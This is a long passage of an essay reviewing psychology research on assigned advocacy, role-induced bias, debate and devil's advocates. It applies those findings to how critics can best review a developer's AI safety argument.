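Separate evidence comes from studies of young adults. In *Arguing against confirmation bias* (2016), participants wrote essays before and after an online discussion, using graphs that supported their view, challenged it or could be read either way. After the discussion, those who had argued to persuade were more likely to misinterpret the evidence than those who had sought agreement. Felton and Crowell (2017) similarly report in *The role of argumentative discourse goals in mitigating my-side bias* that seeking agreement reduced myside bias in later writing more than trying to persuade did.

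But seeking agreement can weaken criticism. Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, review an experiment by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz in which undergraduates who argued to persuade were more competitive and less collaborative, yet produced more critical reasoning. They also cite research suggesting that people who look for common ground may accept ideas without examining them. A reviewer who has to reach agreement with the developer may drop a good objection to do so, especially when the launch date is close.

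Felton and colleagues deliberately paired students who really disagreed, because they thought genuine disagreement was essential. The experiments therefore compare two goals for students who disagree, and do not test the effect of assigning students a side. An organisation could combine an assigned side with either goal. For example, it could ask a critic to build the strongest case against a safety argument and then work out with the argument's authors which objections hold up.

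### Debaters in government agencies

*Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science* (Mitchell, 2010) describes how some American agencies, with help from outside scholars, brought structured debating exercises into intelligence assessment and policy planning. Mitchell connects this to *dissoi logoi*, the ancient Greek practice of airing several sides of a difficult question. Unlike a school programme, which aims to improve the debaters, these exercises are meant to teach the agency's own staff something, even if the debaters learn nothing.

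In 2008, the Environmental Protection Agency hosted the "Water Wars" debates with college debaters from several universities. According to Steiner and Panetta, who rely on Mitchell's account, the agency later reported that arguments from the debates had helped its internal deliberations on science and environmental issues. This is more relevant to safety reviews than students' exam results, because the people making decisions found the arguments useful.

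It is still only the host's opinion of its own event. It doesn't show how many of the arguments were new to the agency, how many were correct, or whether any changed a decision. It also doesn't separate the effect of debating from the effect of having bright outsiders spend weeks on the agency's problems, and the same students might have been just as useful if they had written memos.

An organisation that tried this with a safety argument could, with little extra work, learn whether it exposed new weaknesses. Before the debate, its staff would write down every weakness they already knew. Afterwards, someone who had not taken part would check each of the debaters' objections and count those that were both correct and missing from the list. Asking a second group of outsiders to review the same document without debating it would show whether the debate itself had helped.

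## What does being given a side do to an advocate's judgement?

Someone assigned to attack a safety argument may come to believe the argument is worse than it is. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, which means coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. It is hard to study in ordinary working life because lawyers and politicians largely choose whom they speak for, so an advocate who believes in a cause may have believed in it beforehand. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about court records, which show that expert witnesses favour the side that hired them but not why. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers need people who got their side by chance.

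### Debaters with fifteen minutes to prepare

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. In each round the organisers announced a motion, for example one regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, and randomly assigned two teams to each side. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debated for about an hour. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after it, before they knew who had won. Each motion came up only once, so nobody argued both sides of the same question.

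The surveys measured three things:

- **Beliefs about facts.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For the freedom of movement motion, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
- **Confidence in the case.** Debaters gave the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it, which were taking place at the same time. Their own debate did not count, so the answer reflected how strong they thought the case was and not how well they expected to speak.
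- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion. They had nine possible splits to choose from, and the researchers paid the charities.

Debaters could win money for accurate answers to the first two. If *r* is the probability a debater reports, and *R* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the chance of winning the prize is 1 − (*R* − *r*)². Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, and reports 60%, expects to win 76% of the time. If they exaggerate to 80%, this falls to 72%. A debater who only pretended to believe in their side would therefore expect to win less money on average.

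The two sides had the same average beliefs at the start of the tournament. After the 15 minutes of preparation they no longer did:

| Gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case (online tournaments) | 6.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Charity allocation | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

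Across all four tournaments, the confidence gap before the debate was 5.9 points. The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The charity gap was indistinguishable from zero before the debate but clearer afterwards.

These figures measure the gap between people who argued opposite sides, so they overstate how far either side moved from a neutral position. The judges at the online tournaments answered the same factual questions without a side to defend, and their average fell between those of the two groups of debaters. A critic with this bias would probably be 3 or 4 points away from an impartial reader, not 7.

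Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views closer. None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant, although the study could easily have missed a modest one. The debaters had listened, since those at the online tournaments could name 3.5 arguments for the opposing side on average afterwards, up from 2.8 before. When the online debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, the two sides' answers still differed by about 4 points.

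Experience reduced the bias in debaters' factual beliefs but not in their confidence. The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among less experienced debaters and 4.1 among more experienced ones, while the confidence gaps were almost the same, at 5.8 and 6.2 points. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by hiring experienced critics, because a critic's main task is to judge how strong a case is. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Debaters also knew about the bias. Judges at the online tournaments predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8.

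An assigned side moved debaters' factual beliefs more than their own politics did, but before the debate it moved their charity allocations far less. Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters whose politics fitted the motion with debaters whose politics did not, and found that political fit moved factual beliefs by 4.6 points and charity allocations by 0.38 of a step. So a quarter of an hour with an assigned side changed what people thought was true more than what they cared about. Most of the debaters leaned left, which probably makes the effect of politics look weaker here than it is in the general population. They also wanted to win, so the result does not show that assignment would bias someone who had nothing at stake.

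The size of the effect varied a lot between motions. On hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while some other motions showed no sign of a gap. The debaters also could not look up the facts they were asked about, such as the survey on the Schengen Area, whereas a safety critic who wonders whether the testers gave the model a web browser can usually read the test log. That should limit the bias on questions that the records settle, but it would help less with questions of judgement, such as how much a missing browser matters.

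### Bargainers, lawyers and expert witnesses

Laboratory experiments have generally found larger effects. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series in which researchers assigned people sides in a dispute and had them bargain. In one, 160 participants took opposite sides of a fictitious lawsuit and tried to settle it. According to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues collected, plaintiffs predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more than defendants predicted, and the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement differed by about $17,700. These gaps were 0.83 and 1.09 standard deviations, roughly four times those at the debating tournaments.

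A later experiment in the series varied when people learned their role. Pairs who knew their sides before they read the case materials disagreed more than pairs who found out afterwards. This suggests that much of the bias arises during reading, and Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that it comes from evaluating information selectively. A safety critic normally knows the assignment before opening the document, as did the pairs who disagreed more. The effect may be smaller than it first appeared, since Hippel and Hoeppner found effects about half the original size when they repeated the experiment in 2019. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also report in *Creating Convergence* that a simple intervention can reduce the bias.

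Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects they found averaged only 21% of the size of those in the laboratory studies they reviewed. They suggest this may be because journals favour striking results and experimenters choose cases that leave plenty of room for bias. The everyday effect is probably modest, and closer to the debating figures than to the laboratory ones. But a safety argument full of ambiguous test results may leave as much room for bias as a lawsuit used in a laboratory study.

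Legal training doesn't seem to prevent this bias. Spamann (*Extension*, 2020) found that law students who had argued a randomly assigned side in class made predictions favouring that side within 40 minutes of getting the role. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. Engel and Glöckner (*Role-Induced Bias in Court*, 2013) asked people who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel to predict the court's ruling. The bias remained after the role had ended, even though participants could earn a substantial sum for an accurate prediction. Engel and Glöckner attribute the bias to coherence effects. On this account, people reinterpret separate pieces of evidence until they all fit one conclusion, and the role inclines them towards a particular conclusion from the start.

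Being given a side may shift a person's judgement even if they never argue for it. In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) told online workers that a finance director was on trial for embezzlement, and whether he was guilty. They then randomly made each worker his prosecutor or his defender in a simple computer game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. The workers also read about good and bad things he had done in the past, such as returning extra change or stealing a bicycle, and judged which acts reflected his true self. Defenders said that 77% of the good acts and 33% of the bad ones did, compared with 48% and 69% for prosecutors.

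Professional lawyers behaved much the same way. Melnikoff and Strohminger asked 200 of them to imagine that one party to a lawsuit over trade secrets had hired them, but never had them argue the case. Lawyers for the accused man attributed 69% of his good acts and 47% of his bad acts to his true self, while lawyers for the company suing him attributed 49% of the good acts and 64% of the bad ones. In another experiment, lawyers could win $200 in a lottery if they correctly guessed whether the man had stolen the secrets, but their role still affected how they saw his character. Across ten experiments, Melnikoff and Strohminger also found shifts in beliefs about guilt and punishment.

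Nobody can check what someone's true self is like, so these judgements may be unusually easy to bias. A safety critic sometimes makes similar judgements. In the water company example, the developer left out most of the exercises the model had solved. The critic can establish that this happened, but deciding whether it was deceit or carelessness partly means judging the developer's character, and that decision may affect how far the critic trusts the rest of the document.

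Expert witnesses resemble safety reviewers more closely, because they apply a technical method to a file and are supposed to be impartial. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, using the same case files and two standard instruments. The researchers misled some experts into thinking the prosecution had hired them and others into thinking the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations.

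The bias was much larger on the more subjective instrument, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. It did not affect everyone, and Murrie told the association that most people in the field try to be objective. If people whose job requires impartiality can be biased this way, an explicit instruction to attack could well bias a critic more. The difference between the instruments suggests that the instruction will distort the critic's severity ratings more than their answers to narrow questions, such as how many exercises the testers ran.

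Later experiments have been less consistent. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes one in which letters from the defence or the prosecution did not bias participants. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each was told at random that they worked for the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution, which represents the alleged victim. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the accessory prosecution, but the groups' overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly. The study was too small to rule out a slight difference in ratings, but it suggests that a role can skew which evidence someone emphasises without changing their conclusion much.

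### When advocates search harder

Being assigned a side has so far looked like a source of error, but it might also give an advocate a reason to keep looking after a neutral investigator would have stopped. Lawyers often make this claim for the Anglo-American system of opposing counsel, and Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested it in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*.

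They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in an invented criminal case. A man called Adams had stabbed a friend who knocked him down, and the issue was whether this was justified. The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case, and each further fact cost more than the one before, much as evidence gets harder to find once an investigator has exhausted the obvious sources. Half of the students were advocates, who represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were neutral attorneys, whose instructions were to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought would favour that student's side. (For neutral attorneys, they picked a side for the purpose of counting.)

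| Average number of facts bought | 25% favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 26.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| Neutral attorneys | 20.3 | 22.6 | 23.0 |

When the evidence was going against them, advocates bought 28% more facts than the neutral attorneys. When most of it was favourable, they bought fewer, although that difference could be chance. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral attorney can stop once they are confident about what happened, whereas an advocate can stop once they have enough favourable facts to win, and so has to buy many more if the first ones are unhelpful.

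The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutral attorneys passed on nearly the same mixture they had found, while advocates left out almost everything that hurt their side. They seem to have known what they were doing, since they rated their own conduct as less fair and more biased than the neutral attorneys rated theirs. To see what a judge would have received, Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs:

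| Share of facts reaching the judge that favoured one side | If 25% of the facts found favoured it | If 50% did | If 75% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| An advocate for that side and a neutral attorney | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two opposing advocates | 36% | about 50% | 64% |

Pairs of opposing advocates gave the judge 18 or 19 different facts on average and neutral pairs gave about 20, which was not a reliable difference. The opposing pairs gave an accurate picture of an even case, but they made a lopsided case look closer than it was because the losing advocate searched harder and then passed on only the results that helped their side. Lind and colleagues point out that this distortion could correct for bad luck if the first facts anyone found were unrepresentative. If those facts were representative, the judge would underestimate the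 stronger side.

A safety review usually starts with one advocate already in place, because the developer wrote the document. If the law students' figures carried over and 75% of the evidence supported the claim that the system is safe, a judge who heard from the developer and a neutral reviewer would see 88% support. Appointing a critic to attack the claim would lower that to 64%, turning a 13-point overstatement into an 11-point understatement. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the critic would remove the distortion. If only 25% of it supported safety, the critic would not help, because the judge would see 33% support without one and 36% with one. These figures come from only five to ten pairs in each cell, and the smaller differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that an assigned critic is most useful when the evidence is mixed.

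The experiment leaves out a large part of a critic's work. The students decided how many facts to buy but not where to look, and every fact was true. They could not waste the judge's time with a mistaken objection, so the results measure how hard advocates search and how selectively they report, but not how often they are wrong.

### How the effects would change a critique

Being assigned a side can make advocates work harder, search one-sidedly, and misjudge how strong the case is. These effects often occur together, but they have different consequences for someone assigned to attack a safety argument.

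Extra effort should raise recall, but if critics behave like the law students, they will make that effort mainly when the safety argument looks good at first. The water company document opens with a reassuring comparison in which the model solved 4 exercises and a trainee solved 12. A neutral reviewer might be satisfied and stop there. A critic who still has nothing to report has to keep reading, and may reach the appendix with the pilot study in which office workers broke into the test system. But a critic who notices on the second page that the model had no web browser may think this is enough to win and never open the appendix. The role could therefore improve the review of a document that hides its flaws well, but weaken the review of one with an obvious flaw near the front.

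One-sided search is a different problem, in which the critic looks for flaws but not for the answers to them. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters, while preparing, thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a safety review, one-sided search would lower precision. If the developer had repeated the tests with a browser and described the results in another chapter, a critic searching only for flaws might miss that and object anyway. This mistake does fairly little harm as long as the developer can reply, since the developer has a strong incentive to point to the chapter. It does more harm when the critique goes straight to a judge who has not read the whole document.

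Distorted belief affects what the critic does with objections they have already found, and doesn't help them find more. Most likely, it makes them overrate weak ones. Suppose again that an objection takes a day to check and that missing a flaw loses five days. An objection is then worth raising if it has at least a 20% chance of being right. If the critic overrates every chance by 3.5 points, about half the gap in the debaters' factual beliefs, they will also raise objections whose real chance is as low as 16.5%. Each of these extra objections wastes less than a fifth of a day on average. An error of 15 points would let in objections with a 5% chance of being right, which waste three-quarters of a day each on average, and a long document could prompt dozens of them.

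A uniform error of this kind would not change the order of the objections, so a judge with time to check only five could still take the critic's top five. But role bias may not be uniform. If it is strongest where judgement is most subjective, as it was for the forensic experts, vague objections will rise above precise ones. For example, a complaint that the developer has a poor safety culture could rank above the one about the missing browser.

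Being given a side may also lead advocates to misread which side a fact supports. Law students facing another advocate passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side than those facing a neutral attorney did. Lind and colleagues suspect that the most motivated students mistook unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence supported them did tend to pass on more unfavourable facts (the correlation between that estimate and how far they skewed the presentation in their own favour was −0.60). A safety critic could similarly cite a test result as damaging when it supports the developer. The researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing an unexpected result, so it needs a separate test.

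Searching mainly for arguments on one side may partly explain why advocates' beliefs become distorted. Someone who has thought of five arguments for one side and three for the other will think the first side is stronger unless they allow for having searched mostly on that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that lopsided preparation accounts for 44% of the confidence gap before the debate and 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Figures in the *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (2022) show that the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and both estimates depend on strong assumptions. Hearing the other side's arguments didn't close most of the gap, as it should have if one-sided search were the whole explanation. A developer's reply may therefore correct individual objections and still leave the critic too sure that the safety argument is unsound.

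That confidence could influence a judge. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got slightly higher speaking marks, although the evidence for this is weak. Stevens and Cohen expected devil's advocates to identify with the position they are given, and these experiments partly support that. An organisation that appoints a critic to get a detached opponent may instead get one who has come to believe the assigned position. It would be safer to ask the critic for the evidence behind each objection than for an opinion on whether the system is safe.

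## Does arguing the opposite side correct the bias?

If arguing one side biases a person's judgement, making them argue the other side might correct the bias. Psychologists have mostly tested milder versions, in which people imagine or write down reasons against what they already think. Several of these exercises reduced bias, but researchers usually measured whether people became less confident or less partisan, and seldom whether they found more real mistakes.

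### Imagining the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for overcoming bias. In one experiment, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. According to *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), the researchers told some participants to be as objective as possible and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

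The appeal to fairness had no effect. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each still thought the evidence favoured their side. Participants who imagined the opposite result no longer rated the studies they agreed with as better, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues got similar results without an explicit instruction by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

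This task is much narrower than switch-side debate, because participants only checked whether they were applying the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results and didn't have to build a case for the other side. Whoever wrote the water company argument could do this by asking whether the 40 exercises would still seem a fair test if the model had solved 30 of them. If the writer would then have objected that the exercises were unlike real attacks, the same objection is a reason to doubt the reassuring score of 4.

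A critic could use the same check on the pilot study. If both office workers had failed to break in, the critic would probably have said that two people were too few to show anything. The different standards are partly justified here, because two successes show that a break-in is possible, while two failures wouldn't show that it is impossible. The check can expose a double standard, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it is justified.

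### Writing down contrary reasons

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was.

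Without the lists, volunteers were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the lists, they were 69.7% confident and got 66.9% right, so their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points. More of this improvement came from more correct answers than from lower confidence, although the rise in correct answers could be due to chance.

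In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues compared these judgements with ones the volunteers had made earlier without writing reasons. Calibration error, in the table below, is the average squared difference between how confident people were and how often they were right at that level of confidence.

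| Reasons written | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration error before | Calibration error with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. This result also shows that extra effort is not enough to improve calibration. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote a contradicting reason and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, but only the first group's improvement was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that arguing both sides works less well than arguing only against oneself.

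More worryingly, when people wrote both a supporting and a contradicting reason, the contradicting one was seldom independent of the supporting one, and sometimes only qualified it. A developer who writes that the model solved 4 exercises might add that it could solve 5 on another run, without asking who chose the exercises. People who had to write only a contradicting reason found it difficult, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 because they had written mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant when the researchers included them.

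Even people who wrote down contrary reasons didn't seem to weigh them properly. In the first experiment, a volunteer's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56), but was almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise made people less confident in general, without making them especially doubtful of the answers that faced the strongest objections. *Categorical Confidence* (1983) raises a similar possibility, that asking for contrary reasons works because people take the request as a hint about how to change their estimates. A safety author who becomes less confident for this reason may be closer to the truth, but won't know which part of the argument to fix.

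### Litigants who listed their own weaknesses

Unlike the volunteers in these quizzes, the students in *Creating Convergence* (1997), a bargaining study by Babcock and colleagues, had a side to defend. The researchers paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each pair read the same 27 pages about the case and had half an hour to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff got whatever a judge had awarded. Before bargaining, the students predicted the judge's award and were rewarded for accurate predictions.

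In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students received a short note after reading the case. It said that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling, and it asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
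| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is a large effect for an exercise that takes so little effort. It also worked after the students had read the case with a side in mind, when a demand for accuracy no longer helps, according to Kunda's review. But the size of the remaining bias is very uncertain. The $4,676 gap has a standard error of about $6,100, so the true gap could be zero or as much as $17,000.

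The note also told each side which way its prediction was likely to be wrong. Plaintiffs read that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, so they could have lowered their predictions without thinking of any weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. This makes the warning a less likely explanation, but a third group that read it without listing weaknesses would have been a better test.

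The results also show only that the two sides agreed more. Babcock and colleagues do not report whether the predictions moved closer to the judge's award of $30,560, or whether the listed weaknesses were real. Two litigants could agree on a figure that was badly wrong, just as a developer and a critic could agree about a safety argument after both had missed the pilot study.

Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists, so the students had no reason to hide weaknesses. A safety author whose list goes straight to the person deciding on the launch might include only harmless ones. An organisation could instead let authors write a private list first and use it to improve the document, but reviewers would then lose some useful leads.

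Results with professionals are mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. But *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) reports that asking lawyers why they might not achieve their goals did not improve their calibration. Lawyers may already have thought of the obvious weaknesses in their cases, so listing them again might add little. The same could be true of an experienced safety engineer.

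### When people run out of reasons

Asking for more contrary reasons can make matters worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning how an event turned out, to see it as more predictable than it was. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them who had won, naming the British to some and the Gurkhas to others. Some of these students then had to list ways the other side could have won. Finally, they estimated how likely they would have thought the outcome if they hadn't known it.

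| Group | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48% |
| Told who won, no list | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives listed nearly nine on average, yet became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. Sanna and colleagues explain that the students found the task difficult and took this as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Asking for two alternatives did not backfire, but the fall from 58% to 54% could be chance. Another experiment with 56 students also found that asking for ten backfired. Each group had only about 20 students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

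*Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes a follow-up in which participants listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among participants who blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. That explanation was probably correct in many cases, and would have been for the students reading about the Gurkhas too, because someone who knows little about a subject will struggle to think of alternatives however many there are.

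The quota may explain why these results seem to conflict with the first quiz experiment, in which people listed every reason they could think of and their calibration improved a great deal. Those volunteers wrote only about three reasons per question and had no set number to reach. A form with ten blank spaces for weaknesses could lead a safety author to fill in three, struggle with the fourth and decide that the system must be very safe. An author who knows the system well and has searched thoroughly has some reason to be reassured, but the number of spaces left blank is a poor measure of the author's knowledge or thoroughness.

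A quota would also lower a review's precision if the critic felt obliged to fill it with generic points. One student in the Gurkha study made such a point, writing that an army could have won with more fighters, which is true of many defeated armies.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, propose that considering any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite conclusion, can reduce bias because it leads people to imagine several others. For example, a safety reviewer might consider that the model gives little help to novices but a great deal to trainee analysts, a possibility that a simple defence or attack would miss.

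### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People have difficulty arguing against themselves, as Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory would predict. *Why do humans reason?* (2011) holds that the function of human reasoning is to devise arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments other people offer. A speaker can start with a fairly weak argument and improve it if a listener objects. A listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument means being misled. On this account, people who reason alone do badly because nobody is there to object.

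The theory predicts that people will judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else wrote it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. 237 online participants solved five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an explanation that supposedly came from another person, and could change their answers.

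For one problem, the other person's explanation was really the participant's own. The researchers told participants who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, and told those who had been right that they had given the most common wrong one. Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed a switch. Among the others, 56% rejected their own explanation. The rate was 66% for explanations of wrong answers and 41% for explanations of right ones. In a second experiment with 174 participants, it was 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

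The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their explanations. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, so writing an argument barely helped them notice their mistakes. A few minutes later, the participants who missed the switch were much better at telling their good arguments from their bad ones.

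The participants were still not very good at telling their correct explanations from their wrong ones. If rejecting an explanation counts as an objection, and a wrong answer counts as a real flaw, their recall in the first experiment was 66% and their precision was 70%. Rejecting every explanation would have given a precision of 59%, because 59% of the answers were wrong. The participants had become more critical and somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected two-fifths of their own correct explanations.

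Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests a more sceptical reading. People who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, and the main analysis excluded them. Some of the remaining participants may have paid little attention to the problems or their own answers. An engineer who spent months on a safety argument would certainly recognise it, and might also have thought about it more carefully from the start.

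The design also changed two things at once, because participants thought both that someone else had written the explanation and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues accept that people generally examine an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a separate test in which people's trust in a source did not seem to affect how they evaluated equally strong arguments. The test did not include people's own arguments, but its result makes it more plausible that disagreement mattered more than authorship.

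The distinction between arguing the opposite side and judging someone else's argument matters when choosing who should attack a safety argument. An author who is asked to attack their own argument switches sides but still knows that they wrote it. If two teams exchange documents, each gets an argument that someone else wrote but may still agree with its conclusion. Asking someone to attack the other team's document changes both the side they argue and whose argument they are judging.

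Disagreeing with an argument can also bias how people evaluate it. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. This extra scrutiny can help people find mistakes in a logic problem with one right answer, but in a safety argument full of uncertain judgements it may also produce more objections to sound reasoning.

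### Why switching sides might help

Switching sides may help because it supplies reasons that people would otherwise overlook. The quiz experiments partly support this explanation, since a contradicting reason helped and a supporting one did not. People can often produce such reasons when they have cause to. Trouche and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. Often, more than half of the participants missed the change and then defended the opposite of their original view in coherent detail. But the explanation fits the death penalty experiment less well, because participants became less biased without having to list any new reasons.

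Another explanation is that switching sides makes people treat their own argument as someone else's. The logic experiments suggest that this could have a large effect, but people who switch sides in the ordinary way still remember what they wrote. Leaving a document alone for a few weeks might help a little, and giving it to a colleague would help more.

The remaining explanation is that a biased search for reasons on one side balances a biased search on the other. This is the weakest explanation when one person does both searches in quick succession, because the second search is likely to start from what the first one found. That happened with the volunteers whose contrary reasons only qualified their supporting ones. Two people working separately would not have this problem, but a second person is not always necessary. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis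 Testing Task*, people tried to work out the hidden rule behind a sequence of card plays. They showed less confirmation bias when they had to disprove their own hypotheses, and also when a partner tried to disprove them.

The order in which people give their reasons may not matter much. Koriat and colleagues had another 44 volunteers write one reason for each answer before choosing between them, and calibration did not improve, although some volunteers may have privately chosen an answer first. The point at which people learn their side seems to matter more, since litigants who learned theirs only after reading the case materials were less biased. Someone who will argue both sides of a safety argument should therefore probably read the whole document before learning which side to argue first.

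None of these experiments had people argue fully for a conclusion and then fully against it, and counted the real flaws they found. A direct test could give engineers a safety argument with planted flaws and have one group defend it before attacking it, while another group spends the same total time only attacking it. To test the effect of authorship separately, other engineers could each write a short argument from a misleading set of test results, then attack either their own argument or a colleague's. If engineers found more real flaws in colleagues' arguments than in their own, without raising more false objections, exchanging documents would be a better use of their time than switching sides.

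## Does an appointed dissenter help a group as much as a sincere one?

Psychologists have found that a sincere dissenter usually has more effect on a group than a devil's advocate does. The authors and managers who receive a critique of a safety argument usually believe the argument already, and they may dismiss even a correct objection as a formality if they know the critic had to object. But management researchers have found that groups often plan better with an appointed critic than with none.

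### The same argument from two kinds of dissenter

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment that she began with graduate students in 1998 and published in 2001. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and all of them initially favoured less than $150,000. The researchers controlled what each participant read by writing the other members' messages in advance.

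Two of the other three members always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for a much higher award, or made the same argument after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers coded which side each thought favoured and whether it was the participant's own or repeated something from the discussion or the case materials.

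Participants who faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original view. Nemeth calls this bolstering and says these participants seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

Nobody in that experiment knew what the devil's advocate actually believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether that was the problem. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same scripted dissent in every group. Some participants thought the dissent was sincere. The others knew that the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate. Of these, some did not know the accomplice's own view, some knew it was the opposite of the assigned one, and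 some knew it was the same. Everyone then proposed as many solutions as they could.

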